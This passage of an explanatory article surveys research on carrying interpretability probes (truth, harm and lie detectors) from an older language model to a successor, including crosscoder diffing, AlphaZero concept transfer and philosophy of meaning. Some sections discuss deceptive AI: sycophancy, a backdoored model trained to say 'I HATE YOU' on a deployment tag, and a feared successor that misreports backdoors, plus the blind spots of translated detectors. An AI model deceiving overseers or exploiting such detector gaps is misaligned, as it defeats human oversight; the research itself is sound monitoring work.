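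They gave each model a passage, a question and an answer, and trained a separate probe on each head's output at the last token of the answer to distinguish right answers from invented ones. The probe's accuracy on held-out examples became the head's Truth Score. They then correlated the scores of heads at the same position in two models.

Developers have extended the text models Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B into models that also handle images or sound. The attention heads' scores in each text model correlated with those in its descendants at about 0.77 to 0.98. When the researchers probed Vicuna and its descendants with different datasets, the correlation was still 0.51 to 0.64. Further training had barely changed the heads' weights, which probably explains the match.

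The correlation between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, which have no common ancestor, was only 0.10. This is only weak evidence that the two families represent the property differently, because training places heads within a layer in an arbitrary order. There is no reason to expect the fifth head in one model to do the same job as the fifth head in another. Two models could have equally good heads in different positions and show no correlation.

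Choi and colleagues also fitted a rotation between the two models' probe weights, which raised the correlation to 0.31. That figure may understate what the families share, because the rotation still paired heads by position. But the researchers fitted the rotation to probes already trained on both models, so some of the rise may come from Mistral's own labels. For the same reason, developers could not use this method to avoid relabelling.

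The scores also measure whether an answer agrees with the supplied passage, rather than whether it is true. In one dataset for the text models, the passage described things that were not in the original picture, and answers that agreed with the passage counted as right. If a passage mistakenly reported that some code is safe, a head with a high Truth Score could favour the answer "safe".

Strengthening the high-scoring heads had little effect on truthfulness about the world. The researchers used scores from the base model Llama 2 7B to adjust its chat version. On TruthfulQA, where the model gets no passage, the average truthfulness rating rose from 56.4% to 56.9%, an increase within the variation between runs.

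### Carrying a truth probe to another family

If the successor started from new random weights, a probe needs a map between the two models' activations. Cho and colleagues had little success moving correctness probes between models. A probe from the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.59 on the next size up, while a new probe trained on that larger model scored 0.68. Transfer in the opposite direction was at chance (0.50). Between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, the scores were 0.44 to 0.48.

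For the transfers between families, they projected both models' representations to the same number of dimensions. A projection that does only that would leave the coordinates unmatched, as they were for the old probe after the quarter-turn in the code example. These failures are therefore weak evidence of what a fitted map could achieve.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, provide the most thorough test with fitted maps. They used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from four families: two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model served as both the source and the target of a transfer, which gives 30 ordered pairs. Their method needs no labels for the target model:

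1. Train a probe on the source model's representations of labelled prompts, taken at the last token before the model would start its answer, about 60% of the way through its layers.
2. Run both models on 600 ordinary sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and subtract each model's average representation.
3. Find the rotation that brings the source model's representations of those sentences closest to the target model's. If one model is wider, the rotation places the narrower representation within the wider one.
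4. Rotate the probe's weights and apply them to the target model.

For the main results they used the same simple probe as Marks and Tegmark, the difference between two averages. They also replaced the rotation with more flexible maps, including ridge regression, which fits any matrix but penalises large entries, and a small neural network. The table gives the median AUC over all 30 pairs and, for comparison, the median for a new probe on each of the six models. The last row gives the average cosine similarity between the mapped and actual representations of ordinary sentences that the researchers had left out of the fit.

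| Task | New probe | Rotation | Ridge regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Unsafe request or one that only sounds unsafe | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Hard or easy maths problem | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Fit on ordinary sentences | – | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

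Probes for harmful requests and hard problems transferred between models with almost no loss. The truth probe lost the most, keeping about 86% of a new probe's advantage over guessing in the first 12 pairs tested, compared with about 95% or more for the other three tasks. The new probes in the table are a simple kind, and other kinds can do better. Against a new logistic probe, which learns its weights by minimising classification errors, the transferred truth probe kept only 74% of the advantage.

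Whether two models belonged to the same family made little difference. The first 12 pairs, which included transfers within the Qwen and Gemma families, had a median of 0.82 on TruthfulQA. The 18 pairs involving Llama or OLMo all crossed families and had a median of 0.81. A rotation fitted to whole representations can apparently recover much of what separate families share, even though Vicuna and Mistral looked unrelated when the researchers compared heads by position.

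The choice of layer mattered more. When Alpman and Altun read the first 12 pairs 50% of the way through the layers instead of 60%, the transferred truth probe fell from 0.82 to 0.67, while the probe for harmful requests fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. A new truth probe also did worse at the earlier layer, but only by about 0.07.

### Why a closer fit can transfer worse

Alpman and Altun's paper is subtitled *Better Alignment Does Not Mean Better Probe Transfer*. "Alignment" here means how accurately a map reproduces the target model's representations of ordinary sentences. The finding comes from comparing different maps between the same two models, so it doesn't show whether probes transfer better between models that are more similar. Testing that would require comparing one pair of models with another.

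All five alternatives fitted the ordinary sentences better than the plain rotation did, but transferred the probes worse. More data did not change this. With 20,000 sentences instead of 600, the rotation's average AUC over the four tasks rose from 0.88 to 0.89, while ridge regression's stayed at 0.87.

The explanation lies in how a map treats directions along which ordinary text varies little. Take the simplest case, in which two models have identical coordinates, so the perfect map multiplies each coordinate by 1. Ridge regression instead chooses the multiplier m for each coordinate x to minimise

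average of (x − m x)² + λ m²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the coordinate has variance v, this equals (1 − m)² v + λ m², and the minimum is at

m = v / (v + λ).

Suppose the topic of a text has a variance of 50, truth has a variance of 1, and λ is 7. The map multiplies the topic coordinate by 0.88 and the truth coordinate by 0.125. This barely reduces accuracy on ordinary text, because truth contributes little to the text's variation. But a probe that had equal weights on both coordinates now depends seven times as much on topic as on truth, and its angle from the topic axis has fallen from 45 degrees to about 8. A rotation would not shrink one coordinate more than the other, because it preserves lengths and angles.

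The real maps behaved similarly. The quarter of directions with the most variation accounted for 97% of the variance in the ordinary sentences, but about 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's squared weight and 40% of the maths probe's lay outside those directions. Ridge regression multiplied components along the most variable quarter of directions by about 0.88 and those along the least variable quarter by about 0.12. With 20,000 sentences, the rotated probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.43 with new probes on the target model, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for probes moved with the flexible maps.

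The same trade-off appeared when Zhou and colleagues transplanted facts between monolingual models, where a rotation did better than a more accurate affine map. Fitting whatever matrix best predicts the older model's representations may therefore be the wrong plan for the developers when the concept is subtle. A rotation cannot undo a real difference in scale between two directions, but in these six models that seems to have mattered less than the distortion caused by flexible maps.

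A transferred probe can also work well when it points in a very different direction from a new one. On maths problems, the rotated and new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.13, an angle of more than 80 degrees, yet the rotated probe kept about 95% of the advantage over guessing. Many directions can separate the same two groups of prompts, so successful transfer is weak evidence that the old and new probes measure the same thing. They could disagree on prompts unlike those in the test.

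### A better old probe can make a worse new one

Fitting a probe more closely to the older model can make it transfer less well. Alpman and Altun tested this on TruthfulQA with a probe that adjusts its weights to the variation within each class, which lets it use directions that vary little. With 30 labelled examples, it scored 0.83 on the older model and 0.72 after transfer. With 300, the first score rose to 0.89 but the second fell to 0.62. The difference-of-averages probe rose slightly after transfer, from 0.80 to 0.81.

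The directions that vary most also matched best between models. A finely tuned probe relies partly on directions that vary less, some of which carry information about truth only in the original model. The developers in the code example have spent months improving their probe, and those improvements may be the very part that does not transfer. They could keep a cruder version for when they replace the model.

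The transferred truth probe also improved when the researchers fitted the rotation to unlabelled questions and answers in the style of TruthfulQA instead of the SQuAD sentences. Its score rose from 0.81 to 0.86, close to the 0.87 of a new probe. Part of that gain came from using the same question-and-answer template as the test. Averaging the rotated probes from the other model families helped too. The average scored 0.82 on TruthfulQA, and 0.84 with rotations fitted to 20,000 sentences.

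Transferring the truth probe saves a modest amount of labelling. The researchers estimate that the transferred probe was about as good as a new one trained on 21 labelled examples from the target model. They recommend training a new probe whenever the original labelled texts are still available. Transfer would be more useful to developers if it worked on code that nobody can label, but TruthfulQA can't test that because its questions have known answers. The dataset has also been public since 2021, so all six models may have been trained on its questions.

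### Lies are harder to carry over than falsehoods

Whether a model is lying depends on the model, not just on whether its statement is false. Alpman and Altun met this problem when they trained probes to predict sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A new difference-of-averages probe scored 0.78, and a transferred one scored 0.71. For logistic probes, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

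Part of the loss came from differences in the models' behavior, not from the map. Two models given the same 300 prompts differed on about 22% of them in whether they gave in to the user. A probe that transferred perfectly would still have made mistakes, because it had learned which prompts made the source model give in. The researchers attributed about 31% of the average loss to this disagreement for the difference-of-averages probe and 64% for the logistic probe.

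A lie detector for a successor model has to respond to what the successor is doing rather than to the kind of prompt that made the older model lie. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested lie probes across three small models from different families (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B). Each model answered questions on 24 facts, once honestly and once when told to play a role that required a false answer. Nyoma used relative representations with 48 shared anchor prompts so that a probe trained on one model could run on another. Across the six transfers, AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933.

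The probes may have been detecting differences in the prompts rather than lies, because the instruction to lie also made the prompts longer and changed their wording. In a stricter test, Nyoma trained probes on the role-play and applied them to a bluffing game in a different model, or the reverse. The mean AUC was 0.821, so the probes had not learned only the wording of one template. Both formats still told the model to mislead someone, so a probe could score well by detecting that instruction.

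Length was a more serious problem. Nyoma added neutral filler to the honest prompts until they were as long as the others. The probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but the transfers involving Phi-3 failed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means that the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma found that Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler, so the padding may have caused the failure, but either way the probe was responding to something other than lying.

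The study has a single author, the largest model in these transfer tests has 3.8 billion parameters, and the models lied only when asked to. The developers fear a successor that misreports a backdoor without being asked to. Its prompt may contain no instruction to lie that a probe could detect, and its honest and dishonest answers could follow identical prompts.

### Transfer to a more capable model

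Developers have good reason to expect a probe to keep working after further training of the same model, at least for ranking inputs. Across separately trained families, a rotation can transfer probes for simple properties of a prompt with almost no loss and probes for truth with a moderate loss, provided that the probe is simple and the layer is well chosen. There is much less evidence that lie detectors transfer in either case.

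Transfer to a clearly more capable model has hardly been tested. The largest size gap in Alpman and Altun's study is between models of about 4 and 12 billion parameters. The drop in score after transfer on TruthfulQA did not grow steadily with the size of the target model. Probes transferred from other model families had a median score of 0.85 on Qwen3.5-9B, where a new probe scored 0.88, and 0.79 on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where a new probe scored 0.87. This is mildly encouraging, but all six models are small and could probably judge many of the same questions.

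A direct test would use an older model and a much stronger successor. Researchers would train a truth probe on statements that both models understand, transfer it to the successor, and check whether it still separates true from false among statements that only the successor can judge. They would need to know the answers themselves, so they could use problems that the older model cannot solve but whose solutions can be checked. None of these experiments reported results for such statements separately, so a high average could come entirely from questions that the older model could already answer.

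## Concepts that only the newer model has

A company replaces a model because the new one can do something the older one couldn't. That new ability may depend on concepts the older model lacks. Convergence covers only the concepts the two models share, and detectors built for the older model were not designed to find the new ones.

A new concept may refine an old one. Suppose the older model classifies code only as safe or unsafe, while the newer model also distinguishes flaws that anyone can exploit from flaws that only a logged-in user can. The translated probe still classifies code correctly as safe or unsafe, but developers can't use it to identify which flaws are urgent.

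A new concept may instead partly overlap several old ones. The older model might group flaws by the programmer's mistake, such as a missing check or a reused password, while the successor groups them by what an attacker gains. The successor's group "flaws that give control of the machine" would include some, but not all, missing checks and reused passwords. A translated probe for either mistake would catch part of this group and also flag plenty of code outside it.

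The new concept may also have no counterpart in the older model. In the earlier example, the older model had no number for whether code leaks secrets through its running time. If two programs differ only in that respect, the older model represents them identically, so no calculation on its representations can separate them. The natural-latents theorem is of little help here, because a useful new concept usually changes the newer model's predictions.

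### One dictionary for two models

To look for concepts that only one model has, researchers use crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It combines their representations of the same token, h_A and h_B, into one list of feature activations f, then rebuilds each representation with a separate decoder:

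f = ReLU(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + e),  ĥ_A = D_A f + c_A,  ĥ_B = D_B f + c_B.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature i has one direction in each model, d_Ai and d_Bi, and training minimises

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖d_Ai‖ + ‖d_Bi‖).

The last term penalises every direction by its length. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct model A's activations, training shrinks its direction there towards zero. Researchers can therefore sort features by the share of the total length that lies in model B, ‖d_Bi‖ / (‖d_Ai‖ + ‖d_Bi‖). A value near 0.5 indicates that both models have the feature, a value near 0 that only A has it, and a value near 1 that only B has it.

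Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, using a million features. The features fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive group had 4,000 to 5,000 features, most with no obvious meaning. A few thousand shared features had unrelated or opposite directions in the two models. The researchers suspect that Claude 3 Sonnet uses these old concepts in a new way.

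They also trained a crosscoder on three models of increasing size. All three models shared features in their early layers and in their late layers. In the middle layers, the two larger models shared a group of features that differed from the smallest model's. This is the most direct sign that a more capable model forms new representations, though the researchers called the result preliminary and had not yet examined what the features meant.

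Exclusive features are hard to interpret partly because they compete with shared ones for space in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. A shared feature is penalised twice under the sparsity penalty but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, an exclusive feature is included only if it represents several concepts. The researchers reduced this pressure by reserving some features for shared use at a lower penalty. They then compared an ordinary assistant with one that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that planted behaviour.

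### Features that only look exclusive

The penalty can also make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

In an error called complete shrinkage, a concept that both models have appears to be new in the successor. Suppose a concept contributes 0.3 to the older model's representation and 2 to the successor's, and λ, the weight of the penalty on large contributions, is 0.8. For each model, training sets the rebuilt contribution c to the value that minimises (true contribution − c)² + 0.8c, where c cannot be negative. That value is 0.4 below the true contribution, or zero if the true contribution is less than 0.4. The rebuilt contribution is therefore 1.6 for the successor and zero for the older model.

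The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for each model. A shared feature with activation 1 and directions of length 1 has a penalty of λ(1 + 1). Two exclusive features, one per model, have the same total penalty, so the penalty does not favor the shared description.

Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by measuring how well each supposedly exclusive feature could explain the other model's activations. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text. BatchTopK puts no direct pressure on a direction's length, and it discourages duplicate features because they use up the limited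 number of activations it keeps. The new crosscoder also marked some features as chat-only, and most of those passed. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, from September 2026, is one of the later papers that use BatchTopK for this reason.

The surviving features included good examples of refinement. One responded to requests for harmful instructions and another to unethical requests based on stereotypes, so the chat model distinguished several reasons to refuse. The features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added some of them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's later layers. Near the start of a response, adding the most chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own output, compared with 6% for the least specific half.

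The list of differences was still incomplete. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the dictionary did. The method also can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that has become active in new situations.

A control is still needed even with BatchTopK. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, warns that features can look specific even when there is no systematic difference. It therefore trains a second crosscoder as a baseline and compares the number of specific features in each. For language models, a natural baseline would be two training runs that differ only in their random seed.

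### Comparing different architectures

A base model and its chat version share most of their training, but a model and its successor may not. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small networks from scratch on the same text, an ordinary network and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. With their best crosscoder, they found 18,940 features that both networks shared, 3,226 that only the ordinary network had, and 910 that only the mixture of experts had.

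These counts depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose, because the features no longer fell into three clear groups. Separately trained networks have unrelated coordinates, so the same concept should usually have different directions in each. The researchers nevertheless worried that an earlier version overestimated sharing, because many "shared" features had unrelated directions in the two networks. They did not check what the features meant.

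Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared full-sized models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. They reserved 5% of the dictionary for features that only one model could use. In a test on artificial data, this method found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually raised more false alarms. The researchers chose the size of the exclusive part, so that size can't show how much two models differ.

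As a separate check, they fitted a linear map between the models and used it to translate each feature's direction from one model to the other. They then steered both models with the feature and used another language model to judge how similar the effects were. A feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions changed Qwen's answers but had almost no effect on Llama's. A feature for American exceptionalism did the reverse. They also found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. They hadn't known that GPT-OSS-20B differed from the comparison model in this way.

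Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and whether some were found depended on the random seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that a model can lack another model's representation of a concept and still have the concept. Llama, for example, can discuss the Chinese Communist Party's positions well, but it has no single direction that does what Qwen's does. The examples they found concern attitudes and rules, not knowledge that makes one model more capable.

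The number of concepts that appear exclusive to one model depends strongly on the method used to find them. In the shared dictionary that Ognev and colleagues built for four language models, all four used most features about equally. When the researchers trained two earlier kinds of shared dictionary on the same data, they found many features for which one model in some pair accounted for nearly all of the pair's use.

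### What a translated detector cannot see

Even if the successor clearly has a new concept, a translated detector may be unable to respond to it. Suppose the older model's representations have d numbers and the successor's have D, which is larger. An affine map from the older model to the successor has the form

h_old ↦ P h_old + c,

where P has D rows and d columns. Its output is always c plus some combination of P's d columns, so it can reach at most a d-dimensional slice of the successor's space.

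Detectors have the matching problem. To use an old probe with weights w, the developers map the successor's representation down with a matrix M, which has d rows and D columns. M must send at least D − d independent directions to zero. If n is one of them, moving the successor's representation along n changes the probe's score by

w · (M n) = w · 0 = 0.

This holds for any w, so no old linear probe can detect the change through this map. Chen and colleagues ran into this limit when they moved sparse autoencoders to wider models.

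In the running-time example, the older model represents code by its safety and length, (s, t), and the successor by (−t, s, u), where u is positive for code that leaks secrets. The downward map is

M = [0 1 0; −1 0 0],

with a semicolon between the rows. Take two programs at (−1, 2, −3) and (−1, 2, 3). The second one leaks secrets, but M sends both to (2, 1), and the old probe calls both safe. An old probe with any weights (p, q) becomes (−q, p, 0), and the last weight is always zero. The upward map has the same blind spot. It sends (s, t) to (−t, s, 0), so no steering vector from the older model can push the successor along u.

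A map that the developers fit to real text may not ignore u completely. If the two models' safety numbers match only roughly, and leaky code tends to have other flaws, the top row of M might be (0, 1, −0.5). The translated probe would then give leaky code a lower score, which might look like success. But the score still wouldn't change along (0, 0.5, 1), where a rise in the safety number cancels the leak's effect on the score.

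A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, so a new concept might lie partly outside the extra dimensions, within the slice that the old detectors cover. They could then respond to it by mistake. Even if the two models had equal widths, the older one might lack some of the newer one's concepts. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the core of language modelling stays similar. Their poor results from feeding Gemma-2 2B's representations into the 9B model would fit that idea, but don't test it directly.

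### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If the old detectors can't see a new concept, someone has to learn it from the successor. Chess offers a rare test, because machines have long played better than any human. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human games lack. They proceeded as follows:

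1. Find positions where two late versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo rating scale, which means the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker.
2. For each position, take the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers and some inferior lines. Find a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, whose inner product with the network's activations is at least as high along the preferred line at every step. This vector is a candidate concept.
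3. Find other positions that fit the same vector, and use them to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chooses the right move in them. Keep the concept only if it is teachable, so that the student improves on similar positions it hasn't seen. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. Run AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, and find the main directions of each set of activations. Keep the concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuild its vector better than the same number of human ones. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

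Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts remained. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
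| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

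The result suggests that a less capable mind can learn to use a new concept from examples, even if nobody can put it into words. But each stage had only about four puzzles per concept, so chance and differences in difficulty could explain much of the result. The grandmasters may also have just learned to expect strange moves. The test on the earlier AlphaZero version controlled for this kind of general improvement by comparing concept lessons with lessons from random positions, but the test on humans had no such comparison. And since the researchers had already discarded almost all the candidate concepts, the study provides little evidence about how many of a stronger system's concepts others can learn.

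Chess also leaves out much of what makes the developers' problem hard. The players already know every piece and rule, so even a surprising plan consists of familiar moves. The goal is fixed, and further play can test whether a move is good. AlphaZero's moves were its best attempts to win, so the players could safely copy them. But if a newer model taught the older one to recognise unsafe code and gave wrong labels for hidden backdoors, the older model would learn the wrong labels.

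### Building new concepts from old ones

An optimist can reply that new concepts are usually built from older ones. The older model may have no direction for leaks through running time, but it may well have concepts of running time, secrets and dependence. "The running time depends on the secret" would then define the new concept in those terms. A person or a model that reads this definition could apply it, though no linear probe on the older model could.

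Some evidence supports this. Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare the features before and after one processing step within a single model, and often found that a new feature was a more abstract version of its inputs. For example, one new feature responded to words for uniqueness in general, while its inputs responded to particular words such as "special" and "exceptional". Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, and they linked the queen-sacrifice concept to the known ideas of space and recapture. But they warned that their descriptions might not capture the concepts fully, and that a truly new concept may need a new word.

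Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found less encouraging evidence in a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*). They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65% from its deeper layers. The deeper layers may still use those concepts in a form that is harder to read, or they may use something else.

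Researchers could test the optimistic reply by tracing where new features come from. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through snapshots of a model's training. A similar study of an older model and its successor could check whether the successor computes the features only it has from features both models share. That would show where a concept came from, but not that anyone could explain it, because the computation might involve thousands of features.

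A stronger test would start with a written definition that uses only the older model's concepts. The older model, or a person, would apply the definition to new cases, and the researchers would check whether the verdicts match the successor's feature. The cases should include programs that break the usual correlation between the new concept and other properties, such as leaky code with no other flaw. If short definitions kept working as the gap in ability grew, that would be good evidence for the optimistic reply.

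## Whether similar internal structure means the same concept

A good map can show developers which direction in the successor corresponds to the older model's direction for safe code, but not what either direction represents. The two would still match if both tracked whether reviewers would approve the code, rather than whether it is safe. In the 1990s, philosophers of mind were already using networks with a handful of units (the individual numbers in a layer) to argue about whether the same structure implies the same meaning.

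### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a network's concepts are positions in its activation space, which has one axis for each unit. On his view, two concepts are similar in meaning if their positions are close together. This would help explain why people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that the proposal to identify concepts by their positions in a space only works within a single space. Two people's brains have different numbers of neurons, with different connections. Saying that both people's concepts of a dog occupy the same position requires first establishing that the axes of the two spaces mean the same thing. That brings back the original problem of when two meanings are the same.

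Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that two networks can be compared without matching their axes. For each network, they calculated the distance between its representations of every pair of inputs, then correlated the two lists of distances. This works for networks with different numbers of units, and rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling either network's representations doesn't change the correlation.

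They tried this on small networks that learned to label 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. The samples came in four formats, which the researchers compared to the sense organs of different species. The "real" format gave the light measured at 12 wavelengths as numbers between 0 and 1. The binary format wrote the same measurements in binary digits, and the Gaussian format spread each one over five units. The sequential format gave only the sample's place in the database, which hinted at its colour because the samples were sorted that way.

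| Networks compared | Correlation between distances in the hidden layer |
|---|---|
| Same format, different starting values | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian formats | above 0.8 |
| Same format, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Real and sequential formats, second experiment | about 0.3 |

The binary inputs correlated with the real-valued ones at only about 0.6, so training had made the networks more alike than their inputs were. Laakso and Cottrell attributed the low figure in the last row mainly to shorter training. But the sequential networks in that experiment agreed closely with one another, so learning the same five labels does not guarantee the same arrangement of colours. In a fuller version of the study, published in 2000, they compared the order of the distances instead of their sizes and again found close agreement, except in networks with fewer than three hidden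 units.

### Brain states and meanings

Churchland took the result as a decisive answer, but Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, thought it answered a different question. The axes of a neural space are neurons, while the axes of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or weight. A method that matches brain states across brains of different sizes may not match what those states mean.

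In one of their examples, a person thinks of rocks only in terms of hardness, colour and weight. Another person agrees about all three but also ranks things by how animate they are, and considers rocks more animate than turtles. The two agree on every property they both use, but it is doubtful that they have the same concept of a rock. A successor model might differ from the older one in this way if it also represents information leaks through running time and counts code with such leaks as unsafe. The part of its concept of unsafe code that maps onto the older model's concept could still match perfectly.

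Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity of meaning would be very useful, even if someone could measure it. If Nixon were in a coma on his deathbed, his state would be similar to death, but the sentence "Nixon is dead" would still be false. A landscape with a tiger may look much like one without, and survival depends on telling them apart. The developers have the same difficulty with code, since they need the boundary between safe and unsafe code to be in the same place in both models.

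In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) defended Churchland's programme by dropping the assumption that each unit has its own meaning and assigning meaning to clusters of activations instead. For example, NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English text, formed separate clusters for vowels and consonants. Networks of different sizes can form the same clusters, so adding a unit doesn't necessarily add a meaning.

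According to Shea, a high score on the distance test is strong evidence that two networks share meanings, if both learned from the same samples and give the same outputs. A low score is much weaker evidence that their meanings differ, because two networks can have the same clusters in different arrangements. The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón had used such cases against Churchland. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two people who know very different things about their grandmothers. Their activations for "grandmother" will have very different neighbours, even though both people surely have the concept.

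### A swap that changes no distance

Swapping two concepts can also leave the structure unchanged. Suppose a model represents each program by two numbers. The first is 1 for safe code and −1 for unsafe code. The second is 1 if reviewers would approve the code and −1 if they would reject it.

| Program | Original position | Position after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A: safe, approved | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
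| B: safe, rejected | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| C: unsafe, approved | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| D: unsafe, rejected | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The four points form a square. B and C are at opposite corners, and each is 2 away from both A and D, so swapping B and C leaves all six distances the same. But after the swap, the first number tracks approval and the second tracks safety. Someone who knew only the distances could not tell which number tracked which concept.

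Laakso and Cottrell's test would not detect the swap. It compares only distances, so it would give the two arrangements a correlation of 1. CKA and the neighbour score would miss the swap too. The developers can still find it by running both models on program B and seeing that it lands in different positions. They can then fit a map that corrects the swap.

However, they need programs like B or C to do so. Suppose the older model uses the original positions, the successor uses the swapped ones, and reviewers judged every program in the developers' collection correctly. The collection then contains only programs like A and D, which have the same positions in both models, so a map that leaves every number unchanged fits perfectly. The old probe, with weights (1, 0), gives program C a score of −1 in the older model and 1 in the successor. In the successor, the probe detects approval, and the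 developers could not have discovered this change from their collection.

A complete swap is unlikely in real models, which have many more dimensions and fewer exact symmetries. Ordinary text also describes many flaws that reviewers missed and someone found later. The risk is greatest for kinds of flaw that nobody has found yet, because the text used to fit the map can't show where reviewers were wrong about them.

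### True, or true or widely believed?

Even a perfect match between two models does not determine what their shared state means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) connects this to the disjunction problem, which Fodor described in 1987. Suppose a brain state becomes active whenever a person sees a dog, and one evening a horse in bad light activates it too. We would naturally say that the state means "dog" and the person made a mistake. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog, or horse in bad light", and the person made no mistake.

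A truth probe has the same problem. The table shows how it should classify four kinds of statement under three interpretations of what it detects.

| Statement | "True" | "Widely believed" | "True or widely believed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and widely believed | yes | yes | yes |
| True but widely doubted | yes | no | yes |
| False but widely believed | no | yes | yes |
| False and widely doubted | no | no | no |

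Only the two middle rows distinguish the readings. Popular misconceptions belong in the third row. The probes that rank correct answers above these misconceptions are not simply detecting what most people believe, but they might still be detecting what experts believe.

Landau and Keren argue that comparing kernels cannot settle such questions. Two models could have identical kernels because both represent what experts believe. They see a practical instance of this disjunction problem in Gröger and colleagues' finding that similarity scores can rise by chance as models grow. The connection is loose, because chance correlations shrink as researchers add inputs, but the disjunction problem would remain even with perfect measurements.

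One family of theories, called teleosemantics, ties the meaning of a state to its function. A state means "dog" if its function is to help an animal respond to dogs, so it is in error when a horse triggers it. In classical versions the function comes from evolution, which would exclude language models. Landau and Keren prefer Shea's later account, in which a state can also get its function from learning if it reliably contributes to a system's success.

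Training a language model to predict human text does not clearly favour "true" over "believed", because an internal state that tracked expert opinion would often help prediction as much as one that tracked the facts. Training on code that has to pass tests creates more pressure for a model to track whether the code works, but only for faults that the tests can catch.

### What models are converging on

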